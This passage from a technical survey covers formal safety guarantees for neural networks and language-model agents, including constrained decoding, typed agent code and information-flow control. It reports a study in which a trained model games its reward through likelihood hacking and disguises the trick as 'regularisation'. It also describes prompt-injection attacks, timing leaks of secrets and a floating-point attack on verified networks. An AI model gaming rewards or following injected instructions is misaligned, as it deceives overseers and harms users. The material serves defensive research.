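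Vehicle has *dependent types*, which can contain values such as the length of a list. Its checker can therefore reject a specification that refers to the eleventh output of a network with ten outputs. These types apply to the specification, and an ordinary network verifier produces the proof about the weights.

The method works for the car because its designers could state their requirement in metres and because rescaling is a linear function. A chatbot's developers would need a real-world definition of harmful advice for Vehicle to translate, and a manageable description of the vectors that represent harmful requests. Vehicle's compiler relies on techniques for linear equations and inequalities, which suit sensor readings much better than text.

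The contest has since adopted some of these ideas. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and strict typing. Every benchmark in the regular part of that year's contest had a specification in the new format, and the tools could handle most of them. A specification can now also involve several networks, making it easier to state properties that compare two runs. For example, a specification can express noninterference by giving two copies of a network the same public inputs and different secret ones, and requiring their outputs to be equal.

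## Experiments with outputs restricted by grammar, type or projection

Developers can build a specification into the step that produces the output, rather than prove that the trained weights meet it. The guarantee then holds for every setting of the weights, so retraining does not affect it. Such a system blocks forbidden outputs, in the sense of the first section.

### Numerical outputs

A final layer can enforce a numerical limit directly. If a robot's speed must not exceed 2, the layer replaces the network's output $y$ with $\min(2, y)$. With several outputs, a *projection* returns the point in the allowed set that is closest to the network's output. Suppose the combined power of two motors must not exceed 10. The projection subtracts half of any excess from each motor:

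$$y_i' = y_i - \tfrac12 \max(0,\ y_1 + y_2 - 10).$$

Outputs of 8 and 6 become 6 and 4. The correction is a ReLU, so developers can train the network with this layer in place. The limit can also depend on the input, for example by allowing less power when a person is nearby.

The effect of projection on accuracy depends on the allowed set. The set here is *convex*, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Projecting onto a convex set never moves an output further from a correct answer inside the set. If the right powers are 5 and 5, the correction above reduces the error from about 3.2 to 1.4. Projection can reduce accuracy if the limit excludes the right answer. If the right powers are 8 and 5, the same correction increases the error from 1 to about 2.2.

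Projection works less well when the allowed set has gaps. Suppose a motor must avoid speeds between 3 and 5 because they make the machine vibrate. Projection changes 4.1 to 5. If the right speed is 3, this increases the error from 1.1 to 2. Projection also changes 3.9 to 3, so the small difference between outputs of 3.9 and 4.1 becomes a large jump in speed.

Hard limits can also slow training. When $y = 5$, slightly changing $y$ has no effect on $\min(2, y)$, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weights. The smooth function $2/(1 + e^{-y})$ also stays below 2 and its slope is never zero, but at $y = 6$ the slope is only about a hundredth of its value at $y = 0$.

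### Removing tokens that lead to illegal outputs

For text, constrained decoding applies the rule one token at a time. It removes every token that would make a legal output impossible, and the decoding method selects from the rest.

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a request for a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. Suppose the model has written `1+2`. The decoder forbids `+` as the next token, because that would leave the even number 2 in the sum for good. It allows another `2`, because the text can still become `1+221`.

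The decoder therefore has to check whether a partial text can still be completed. If it tested only finished texts, the model could write `1+2+` and continue at length with no chance of success. If it applied the rule directly to the partial text, it would reject `1+2` too early. Ordinary type checkers are unsuitable for the same reason, as they judge complete programs.

The guarantee follows by induction:

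1. The empty text can be completed to a legal output.
2. If the current text can be completed, at least one next token keeps it completable, and the decoder accepts only such tokens.
3. The decoder accepts the end token only if the text is already legal.

Every finished output is therefore legal. The argument uses no property of the network, so it holds for any weights and any prompt. The decoder applies an exact rule, whereas the guardrail in C-SafeGen estimates whether a text is safe.

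The guarantee doesn't ensure that the model finishes. It could keep adding odd numbers until it reaches the length limit, and the text at that point may not be legal.

If the completability check accepts a partial text that has no legal completion, the decoder wastes time, but a final test of the finished output still catches any violation. If the check rejects a partial text that could be completed legally, the output remains legal, but the model can no longer produce some legal outputs.

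The software also has to be correct. A model's tokens rarely match the symbols of a programming language, so the decoder has to align the two. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) report in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that other tools often crash or produce incorrect outputs.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that the method works with any decoding rule but needs the model's probabilities at each step. If users of a hosted model can't access these probabilities, as may happen, only the provider can apply the restriction.

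Restricting outputs to a grammar can add little computation. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) describes a method that is almost as fast as unconstrained decoding, after some preparation for each combination of grammar and vocabulary.

### Type-constrained code

Grammar rules catch few of the errors that language models make in typed programming languages. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found that about 94% of compilation errors in TypeScript code from six models were type errors and 6% were grammar errors. They therefore built a decoder that also enforces types.

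In one of the paper's examples, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` takes text. On its own, the model would have closed the bracket, causing an error. The decoder searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds `.toString()`, and lets the model continue with it.

The six models had between 2 and 34 billion parameters. Each model attempted 159 programming problems four times, and 292 programs failed to compile without the constraint, compared with 94 with it. On a second set of 384 problems, the number fell from 248 to 117. Most programs compiled even without the constraint, so the share that passed all tests rose only modestly, from 79.6% to 81.8% for the best model on the first set.

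Some errors remain because the model doesn't always finish the program. In one case, the decoder blocked a `.sort` operation that didn't exist. The model chose `.toString` instead and then kept adding operations without finishing.

Checking every token in the vocabulary at each step was so slow that no program finished within five minutes. Mündler and colleagues instead check only the token the model picks, and the model picks again if that token fails. In a test with the smallest model, the first choice passed 99.4% of the time. This method increased the median time per program by 39% on the first set of problems and 52% on the second.

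These results depend on how the researchers applied the constraint. Their decoder supports only part of TypeScript, so they kept every unconstrained program that compiled and used the constraint only to replace those that didn't. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) applied the same decoder to every program, and the results got worse. On the first set of problems, at the lowest temperature, the best model solved 72.3% with the constraint and 82.3% without it.

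The main cause was that the decoder rejects many valid programs. Without the constraint, one model wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the decoder would have rejected 982 of them. For example, TypeScript allows a program to call a function defined further down, but the decoder doesn't. When a model tried to call `isPalindrome` before defining it, the decoder blocked the name after `is`. The model then wrote `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else, so the program had the right types but gave wrong answers.

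Biagiola and colleagues then tested a decoder that accepts every valid text in a simple configuration file format. With this decoder, constrained models did better than unconstrained ones, by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model. Performance fell by up to 97% when the researchers deliberately removed features from the grammar.

A developer who has only an incomplete decoder can generate code without the constraint, compile it, and apply the constraint only if compilation fails, as Mündler and colleagues did in their test. Every accepted program still has to pass the compiler.

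### Building a program together with its proof

TyFlow, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *TyFlow*, doesn't generate programs as text. The model chooses typing rules, and these choices build a program and the proof of its types at the same time. To apply a function that returns its input to the value `true`, the model takes these steps:

1. It chooses the rule for applying a function. The program now has two empty slots, a function and an argument, and the argument must have the function's input type.
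2. It fills the first slot with the rule for defining a function.
3. It chooses the rule for variables, so that the function returns its input `x`, and gives `x` the type Bool.
4. The second slot now requires a Bool, and the model chooses `true`.

The system rejects any rule that doesn't fit the current slot. Huang and colleagues proved that this method can produce every well-typed program and no ill-typed ones.

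In the TyFlow experiments, two models were trained on SuFu, a small language with few existing programs, and on a subset of Java. The table compares TyFlow with the same models trained to write ordinary text.

| Language and model size | Compilation errors, text | Compilation errors, TyFlow | Solved at first attempt, text | Solved at first attempt, TyFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuFu, 220 million | 83.1% | 0% | 24.1% | 37.9% |
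| SuFu, 2 billion | 61.2% | 0% | 29.3% | 43.1% |
| Java, 220 million | 38.5% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 11.9% |
| Java, 2 billion | 15.2% | 3.1% | 17.9% | 23.2% |

The remaining Java errors come from rules that the researchers' version of the type system omits, such as the ban on code that can never run. The test sets were small. The smaller model's improvement amounts to eight problems out of 58 on SuFu and about one problem on Java.

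Huang and colleagues argue that this representation helps the model learn the type system itself. But when they switched off all checks for the smaller model on SuFu, 74.3% of its programs failed to compile. Structural checks reduced this to 72.1%, and adding type checks reduced it to zero. The network learned to solve more problems, but the typing guarantee comes from the system that rejects bad choices.

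They also suggest that a richer type system could enforce any safety property that a program can decide, though a program can't decide whether an output is free of harmful advice.

### Free text inside valid programs

Nagy and colleagues used ChopChop for type checking and for a much stronger constraint, that the output be equivalent to a given program. Users supply rewriting rules, such as $x + y \to y + x$. The tool stores the programs these rules can produce from the given one, and allows only tokens that can lead to one of them. No procedure can recognise every pair of equivalent programs, so the tool rejects some correct answers.

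The experiments used three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters at five temperatures, on 10 equivalence tasks and 72 TypeScript tasks. The table adds up the successes for all models and temperatures. Its equivalence results are from the version in which the prompt included an instruction to mark where the code begins and ends.

| Method | Equivalent program (of 150) | TypeScript that compiles (of 1,080) |
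|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 26 | 781 |
| Grammar only | 39 | 651 |
| ChopChop's full constraint | 124 | 932 |
| Decoder by Mündler and colleagues | not tested | 1,035 |

The grammar alone made the TypeScript results worse, probably because it covers only part of the language and so blocks programs that would have compiled. Mündler and colleagues' decoder supports a larger part of the language.

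One failure under the grammar constraint matters particularly for safety. In the small language used for the equivalence tasks, programs apply a function by putting its name before its arguments, as in `sqrt x`, so a row of ordinary words counts as a valid program. One model began its answer with "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program", and the grammar accepted the sentence as a function called `Here` applied to the remaining words.

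The same can happen in any format with room for free text. A grammar can require an answer to be a record with a field called "advice", but if that field can hold any string, it can hold dangerous advice. A program that passes a type checker can contain arbitrary text in its comments, and it can delete files.

The equivalence constraint blocked the English sentence because its words aren't variables in the original program. It also stopped a model from leaving out part of a calculation. When asked to rewrite `start + (end - start) * scale` under the grammar constraint alone, the model omitted the final `+ start`. The full constraint doesn't let it end the program there. Every accepted output is safe, provided that the original program is safe and the rewriting rules preserve its behaviour.

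The full constraint still failed on some tasks because the model ran out of time or tokens. For example, a model may declare a value as constant and later try to change it. When the decoder forbids the change, the model may fill the remaining space with blank lines, comments or long arithmetic expressions. The checks added between 49 and 564 milliseconds per token, depending on the task, model and temperature. Without them, the largest model took 81 milliseconds per token.

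### Masking changes the probabilities

Removing illegal tokens also changes how likely the legal outputs are. Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The probability of a legal continuation is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B.

| First token | Probability | Chance of a legal continuation | Probability of a legal output | Share of legal outputs | Share under masking |
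|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.1 |

If we sampled freely and kept only the legal outputs, about 9% of those would start with A. Masking allows both tokens, because either can lead to a legal output, so the model still picks A 90% of the time. Masking then forces it into a continuation that has only a 1% probability without the mask.

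In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the general formula. After a partial text $s$, the correct probability of the next token $t$ is

$$Q(t \mid s) = \frac{P(t \mid s)\, c(st)}{\sum_{t'} P(t' \mid s)\, c(st')},$$

where $c(st)$ is the probability that free sampling would turn the text $st$ into a legal output. Masking replaces $c$ with 1 whenever it is above zero.

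They demonstrated the effect with the language model Mixtral. When asked for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, the model complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows only `00000` and five-digit strings that start with 1. With masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1, because the decoder forced the model to write `00000` whenever it started with 0.

This distortion can make a system less safe. Suppose the only legal continuation after A is harmful. Masking then raises the probability of the harmful output from 0.009 under free sampling to 0.9. A bound on the probability of harm under free sampling therefore doesn't apply once a developer adds a mask.

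The exact remedy is *rejection sampling*, which means generating complete outputs freely and discarding the illegal ones. This takes about ten attempts per legal output in the example, and may take far too many under a strict grammar. Huang and colleagues compared TyFlow with rejection sampling, which they treated as equivalent to constrained decoding. Because masking distorts the probabilities, their comparison doesn't show how TyFlow would perform against masking.

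Park and colleagues propose ASAp, a method that starts with masking and learns from its own samples. Suppose its first sample starts with A. ASAp records that only 1% of the probability after A is legal, so the weight of A falls from 0.9 to 0.009. The weight of B is still 0.1, so A has a probability of about 0.083 in the next sample. Once ASAp has also sampled B, it lowers B's weight to 0.09, and A reaches the correct value of 0.091. Park and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the correct values for any grammar.

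ASAp can converge slowly on longer outputs. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), it can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. *TreeCoder* (2025) compares it with two alternatives that also converge to the correct distribution. One repeatedly revises complete outputs, and the other develops many partial outputs in parallel, which suits GPUs but uses more memory.

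Learning an approximate correction in advance takes less computation. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) learns one from 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar. The correction depends only on the grammatical state of the partial text, so it ignores differences in meaning that the grammar doesn't record. Developers can also train the model to prefer legal outputs. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded their best model for programs that the incomplete TypeScript decoder accepts. On the first set of problems, this raised its success rate under the constraint from about 72% to 77%, still below its 82% without the constraint.

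### Leaving room for reasoning

A strict grammar can also prevent a model from working out the answer. Suppose the task is to decide whether a route exists between two places in a city of one-way streets, and the grammar allows only "yes" or "no". The model then has only a single run of the network to find the answer. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for cities of every size, unless two complexity classes that researchers widely believe to be different are equal. If the model may write out intermediate steps first, a transformer with suitable weights can solve the problem.

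Their remedy is to let the model reason freely and apply the grammar only to the final answer. On two sets of reasoning problems, this improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points compared with ordinary constrained and unconstrained decoding.

The guarantee then covers only the answer. The reasoning can contain any text, so a developer who wants to keep forbidden text from users has to hide the reasoning or check it separately.

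### A language that excludes one form of cheating

A typed language can also rule out one way of gaming a reward. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write *probabilistic programs*, which describe how random processes could have produced some data. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that its program assigns to the data, so programs that explain the data better should score higher.

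Take three coin flips, which have eight possible results. A program for a fair coin gives each a probability of ⅛. A program for a biased coin gives some results more and others less, but the eight values still add up to 1. Karwowski and colleagues define *likelihood hacking* as breaking this rule. If $Z_p(y)$ is the value that program $p$ reports for data $y$, the program cheats if

$$\int Z_p(y)\, dy \ne 1$$

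for at least one setting of its parameters. For coin flips, the integral is a sum over the eight results.

Common probabilistic programming languages make such cheating easy. A `score` instruction can add any number to the logarithm of the reported probability. Adding 10 multiplies every reported probability by about 22,000, although the program explains the data no better. A program can also add two probability distributions without averaging them, which doubles the total probability. Or it can count the same measurement twice. For example, if a narrow distribution has a density of 4 at the measured value, counting the measurement twice gives 16.

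To see whether a model would discover these tricks, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write programs for three random yes-or-no results. The prompt listed PyMC's version of the `score` instruction among the permitted constructs. Without such tricks, no program can get a reward above zero here, because no probability exceeds 1. Programs that used them appeared within five training steps in both runs, and the highest rewards were between 7 and the cap of 20. Some programs labelled the added score "regularisation", the name of a legitimate technique.

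Cheating remained rare in these short runs. Of about 34,600 valid programs, 1,410 used the `score` instruction and 106 had a reward above zero.

Karwowski and colleagues then defined a restricted language with three rules:

1. A program must observe each data point exactly once. It can use the value elsewhere only after observing it.
2. There is no `score` instruction.
3. Programs can't add probability distributions together.

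They proved that for every program that passes this language's type checker, and every setting of its parameters,

$$\int Z_p(y)\, dy = 1.$$

The proof follows the program's structure. Each observation contributes one proper probability distribution, and nothing else can change the score. With two data points, the reported value is therefore $q(y_1)\,q(y_2 \mid y_1)$. Summing over all values of $y_2$ gives $q(y_1)$, and then summing over $y_1$ gives 1.

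Like a type soundness theorem, this result covers every program in the language, however hard a model searches for loopholes. The result was possible because this form of cheating has an exact numerical definition. The model can still write a program that cheats, but the checker rejects it before it earns a reward.

The theorem applies to an idealised language, and the researchers built two checkers for real ones. Their checker for PyMC rejected all 20 cheating programs in a test set and accepted the one honest program. The test programs were taken from the highest-scoring ones, which all relied on the `score` instruction, so the result shows little about whether the checker catches other tricks. PyMC programs can also alter their own parts while running, which makes a complete check impossible.

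The second checker, SafeStan, checks programs in Stan, a more restrictive language. Karwowski and colleagues used a light version of it in a training run with 4,800 programs. This version penalised eight programs, five of them only because a comment mentioned the forbidden instruction.

Some honest models also break SafeStan's rules, for instance by using `score` to include expert knowledge. Of 1,163 published Stan models, 62% fit SafeStan with minor changes or none. The researchers estimate that two additions, including a built-in way to combine distributions properly, would raise this to 79.5%.

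## Experiments with agents that act through typed code

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions it requests, such as sending an email or deleting a file. No type system can recognise harmful text, but an agent can perform only a limited set of actions. Developers can therefore let the model write anything and try to prove limits on what its output can do.

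Much of this work aims to stop *prompt injection*. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise recent emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The model reads both requests as text and may follow either. Rules about single actions don't prevent this, because an agent may need permission both to read private files and to use the network, and it can leak a secret by reading a file and then sending its contents.

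In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a program instead of requesting actions one at a time. A compiler checks the whole program, which runs only if it passes. The programs are written in Scala 3, a general-purpose language with an experimental feature called *capture checking*.

### How capture checking works

A *capability* is a value that a program must hold to perform an effect such as writing a file, and that the program can't create for itself. Capture checking records in a function's type which capabilities the function uses. For example, a function that writes text to the file `f` has the type

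```
String ->{f} Unit
```

`Unit` means the function returns no useful value, and the braces list its capabilities. A function of type `String -> String`, with no braces, is *pure*. It can calculate a result from its input but can't write, print or send anything.

TACIT, the tool that Odersky and colleagues built, uses pure functions to protect secrets. When a program reads a file from a folder marked as classified, it receives the content in a wrapper that it can't open. The wrapper's `map` operation applies a function to the content and wraps the result again, but it accepts only pure functions. The compiler accepts this program, which removes the spaces around a secret key:

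```
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val key = readClassified("secrets/key.txt")
  val trimmed = key.map(k => k.trim)
  println(trimmed)
}
```

The last line shows the user the key, but the agent receives only `Classified(****)`. The compiler rejects a program that prints from inside the wrapper:

```
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val key = readClassified("secrets/key.txt")
  key.map(k => println(k))
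}
```

Printing requires a capability, so the function inside `map` isn't pure. The model can still write this program, so the leak is blocked rather than impossible, as the first section uses those terms.

Capabilities also expire. `requestFileSystem` grants access to files only within its outer braces. An agent might try to keep that access by returning a function that reads a file later. That function's type would have to list a capability that doesn't exist outside the braces, so the compiler rejects the program.

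An agent often has to work with the meaning of a secret document, for example to summarise it. TACIT can send the document to a second model that the user trusts, which runs locally and has no tools. The summary comes back in a wrapper, so the agent can save it to a classified file without reading it.

### Three requirements

Odersky and colleagues list three properties that the agent's language needs.

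*Capability safety* means that programs can't forge capabilities or conceal that they use them. Full Scala isn't capability-safe because its casts and reflection can remove a capability from a type. TACIT therefore restricts agents to a "safe mode" without these features.

*Capability completeness* means that every effect relevant to safety requires a capability, unless the system confines the effect while the program runs. For example, a pure function needs no capability to fail with an error message that includes the secret, so TACIT catches the error and can wrap it too. Completeness also depends on the setup, because an agent that keeps its ordinary command line can bypass the compiler. The README of lampepfl's *TACIT* repository therefore recommends switching off the agent's built-in tools.

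*Local purity* means that the language can require a particular piece of code to be pure, as `map` does, while allowing effects elsewhere in the program.

With these properties, the wrapper should provide a form of noninterference, since a secret can't affect what the agent sees. The core of capture checking has machine-checked soundness proofs, but Odersky and colleagues write that a further argument is needed to show that safe mode provides capability safety and local purity.

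The guarantee also doesn't cover timing. An agent could pass `map` a pure function that runs for a minute if the first bit of a key is 1 and stops immediately otherwise. The delay would reveal that bit, and 128 such programs would reveal a 128-bit key. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that most systems for controlling information flow tolerate a leak of at least one bit per run, because an observer can see whether the program finishes.

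### Tests with planted secrets

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of passwords and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections each, and added 11 tasks in which the user asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them. They ran all 131 trials with and without the wrapper. The completion rates in the table cover only the 120 trials with ordinary tasks.

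| Model | No leak, with wrapper | No leak, without | Tasks completed, with wrapper | Tasks completed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 of 131 | 129 of 131 | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 131 of 131 | 120 of 131 | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, safety depended on the model's training. MiniMax M2.5 revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 malicious tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed them in 2.

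The perfect scores are weak evidence by themselves. Even if the trials were random draws from real use, 131 clean results would show only that the leak rate is below about 2.8%, at 95% confidence. The compiler provides a stronger reason to expect no leaks, because it applies the same rule to every program, including those written by a model trying to steal the secrets.

### Does typed code make agents less useful?

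The researchers also compared typed code with ordinary tool calls on two standard benchmarks. τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, typed code | Retail, tool calls | Retail, typed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
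| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Typed code did slightly better in all six comparisons. Odersky and colleagues attribute this to clearly structured data and to the compiler's error messages, which help the model correct its programs. Depending on the model and domain, between 0.3% and 7.9% of programs needed a retry, usually only one.

MiniMax M2.5 was the only model tested on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. It solved 43.3% with ordinary tools and 41.7% with typed code, a difference of five problems. Neither benchmark measures safety, but the results suggest that agents can work under these restrictions with little loss in performance, even though models have few examples of capture checking to learn from.

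### Labelling data while the agent runs

Other designs track data instead of code. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. When an agent combines several pieces, the result inherits all their restrictions. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carl may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. If an agent's context contains an untrusted email, a fixed rule can prevent the agent from sending messages to outside addresses.

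A simple version of this makes agents nearly useless, because reading one untrusted email can block most later actions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in variables and gives the main model only the variables' names. The model can still pass a variable to a tool without reading its content.

Some tasks, such as "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", require reading the variable's content. For these, a separate model without tools reads the variable, and constrained decoding forces its answer into a fixed format. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", an attacker may be able to cause the wrong answer but can't pass on an instruction.

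Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks with planted instructions. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack. When policies were enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the policy checks switched off, however, the extra machinery led FIDES to complete 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent, and attacks succeeded against both.

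In CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, one model plans the actions without reading untrusted data, and another reads that data but can't act. An interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on AgentDojo and compared its task completion with published figures for CaMeL.

| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel |
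|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

Each system let through one attack in 1,926 trials. Odersky and colleagues describe the completion rates as comparable, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT's rate was more than 20 percentage points lower on two of the four sets of tasks.

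The theorems behind these designs are narrower than the test results may suggest. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, the noninterference theorem for FIDES covers one agent loop with a fixed control structure. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally express requirements about a whole run, such as "after every payment, the agent eventually sends a receipt".

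### A type system for the agent itself

TACIT checks the programs that an agent writes. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, instead treats the whole agent as a typed program. A call to a language model with the prompt $p$ and settings $\theta$ is a function from strings to strings:

$$\mathbf{lam}\; p\; \theta : \mathrm{Str} \to \mathrm{Str}.$$

Liu calls the model an *oracle*, meaning here a black box that returns a string, not a test for unsafe responses. The calculus combines model calls with tools, branches, memory and loops with a maximum number of steps. It also has a *guard*, which checks whether an output meets a condition $P$. An output that passes has the refinement type $\{x : \mathrm{Str} \mid P(x)\}$.

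Liu's progress theorem states that a well-typed agent is finished, can take another step, or has stopped because a guard rejected an output. A model call can always take a step because Liu assumes that the model returns some string for every input, and makes the same assumption about tools. A guard can take a step only if its condition holds, so a failed guard is the only permitted stuck state. Liu also proved preservation and checked both proofs in Coq, a proof assistant. Together, the two theorems guarantee that a run can end only with a value of the declared type or a guard failure.

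The theorem guarantees almost nothing about which string the agent returns, because safe and harmful responses have the same type. A guard rejects only responses that fail its condition. In one of Liu's tests, the guard required exactly three words, so "delete every backup" would pass.

Liu assumes a temperature of zero, so that each prompt has one response. Type safety should extend to sampling, because every sampled response is also a string, but Liu leaves that proof for later. Real tools can time out, which the calculus doesn't model.

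According to another theorem, an agent with a maximum of $n$ steps runs at most $n$ rounds of its loop, assuming that every model and tool call finishes. With 20 rounds and one model call per round at $0.01, the model calls cost at most $0.20. The theorem relies on the loop calling itself at most once per round, which ordinary agent loops do but the typing rule shown in the paper doesn't require. A loop that calls itself twice per round could take up to $2^n - 1$ rounds, or about a million for $n = 20$.

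Liu used the calculus to build a checker for the files that developers use to configure agents. It flagged 94.1% of 835 configurations from GitHub as incomplete, for example because they included no way to end the loop. Liu examined 50 of the reported errors by hand and found that 27 were genuine. In the other 23 cases, separate code supplied the missing part. The checker finds mistakes in how developers assemble an agent and does not examine the content of the agent's responses.

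### Proofs attached to each action

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, attaches a machine-checked certificate to each action. Developers write a *precondition*, which must hold before the action, and a *postcondition*, which must hold afterwards. Before an agent deletes a file, for instance, the file might have to be in a certain folder, belong to the user and be more than 30 days old. Afterwards, it must be gone. The model only proposes actions, and a small program outside it determines whether they run. A certificate for a whole sequence of actions also proves that each one starts from the state the previous one left.

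Koomullil tested the precondition checks on file-management tasks. GPT-5 refused more than 95% of the planted instructions in a preliminary test, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the agent's runs to test the checks without depending on the model's judgement. The checks blocked 12 of the 18 actions, while a list of forbidden command patterns blocked five. Neither method blocked any of six legitimate actions that changed or deleted files.

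The result fell well short of Koomullil's target of 95%, but the proof system had not failed, because all six missed actions complied with the written rules. Five were deletions within a limit of five per task, and the check blocked the sixth deletion. The other action moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files had no condition on a file's age.

Koomullil also applies certificates to text. One type divides an answer into claims, and a language model estimates whether the retrieved documents support or contradict each one. The system withholds the answer if contradicted or disputed claims have too much weight. In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the system caught every planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of good answers. The proof covers the calculation and the threshold, but not the model's judgements.

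### Harm within the rules

In the airline test, agents could call `cancelReservation` with any string as the reservation number, so a call that cancelled the wrong customer's flight would still type-check. Odersky and colleagues explicitly exclude such mistakes from their guarantee. A stricter interface could accept only the current customer's reservations, but it still couldn't establish that the customer wanted to cancel.

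Whoever writes the policy also has to anticipate where secrets are and what each permission allows. TACIT protects files in folders that someone has marked as classified. If a developer copies a password into an ordinary settings file, the agent receives it as ordinary text and may print it. Permission to run other programs can be even riskier, because capture checking doesn't apply inside them. One example in TACIT's documentation allows an agent to run `python`, and a Python script could read a classified file directly unless a separate sandbox prevents it.

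TACIT let through only one attack on AgentDojo, and it involved no forbidden action. A user asked the agent to book a particular hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different one in the hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in full, including the attacker's recommendation. The policy allowed public reviews to reach the user, so Odersky and colleagues don't count this as a flaw in the type system. But a person who reads such text may act on it, for example by calling a fraudulent phone number, and a compiler can't check for that.

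## Where a proof and a deployed system can differ

TACIT enforced its rules correctly when an agent passed on a planted hotel recommendation, and the attacker's text still reached the user. Any proof can leave a gap like this, because it concerns a mathematical description of a system. Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before a safety proof applies to the system people actually use:

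1. The program that checks the proof accepts only valid proofs.
2. The axioms behind the proof are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction.
3. The formal specification expresses what people mean by safety.
4. The mathematical model matches the deployed system.

The proof itself establishes none of these. For neural networks, the fourth condition can fail in the arithmetic.

### Rounding errors

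Most verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers use *floating-point* numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent the next whole number. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result. If we add 1 to 16,777,216 twice and then subtract 16,777,216, we get 0, but we get 2 if we add the two 1s together first.

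Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit such errors. They trained two small image classifiers and used a complete verifier, MIPVerify, to prove that small changes to certain images don't alter their labels. Their attack has three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just complete the proof.
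2. Find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a different label.
3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixel values, staying within the permitted region, until a rounding error produces the other label.

They tried this on 64 images with five standard implementations of the network's calculations. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an altered image that the network labelled differently, although the verifier had ruled this out. For the 32 CIFAR-10 photographs, the number of successes varied across implementations, from 6 with one GPU method to 25 with a faster method that has larger rounding errors.

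The attack uses images chosen to be at the edge of what the verifier can prove, so it doesn't show that proofs about ordinary photographs are wrong. CROWN, which uses looser bounds, couldn't prove robustness for any of the darkened digits, so it produced no false results for them. A developer might therefore verify a slightly larger region than necessary and use the difference as a safety margin. Jia and Rinard warn that this offers no guarantee, especially if an attacker can choose the weights. They built a network for which CROWN's result was false under all five implementations.

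Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, compared ordinary and manipulated weights. The experiments used a certifier based on a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, which limits how fast the gap between the winning score and another score can shrink as the input changes. If the gap is $m$ and the input can move by at most $\varepsilon$, the label can't change as long as

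$$m > L\,\varepsilon.$$

If the top label's score leads the next by 2, and that lead can change by at most 5 per unit of distance the input moves, then moving the input by 0.3 shrinks the lead by at most 1.5 and the label stays the same. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

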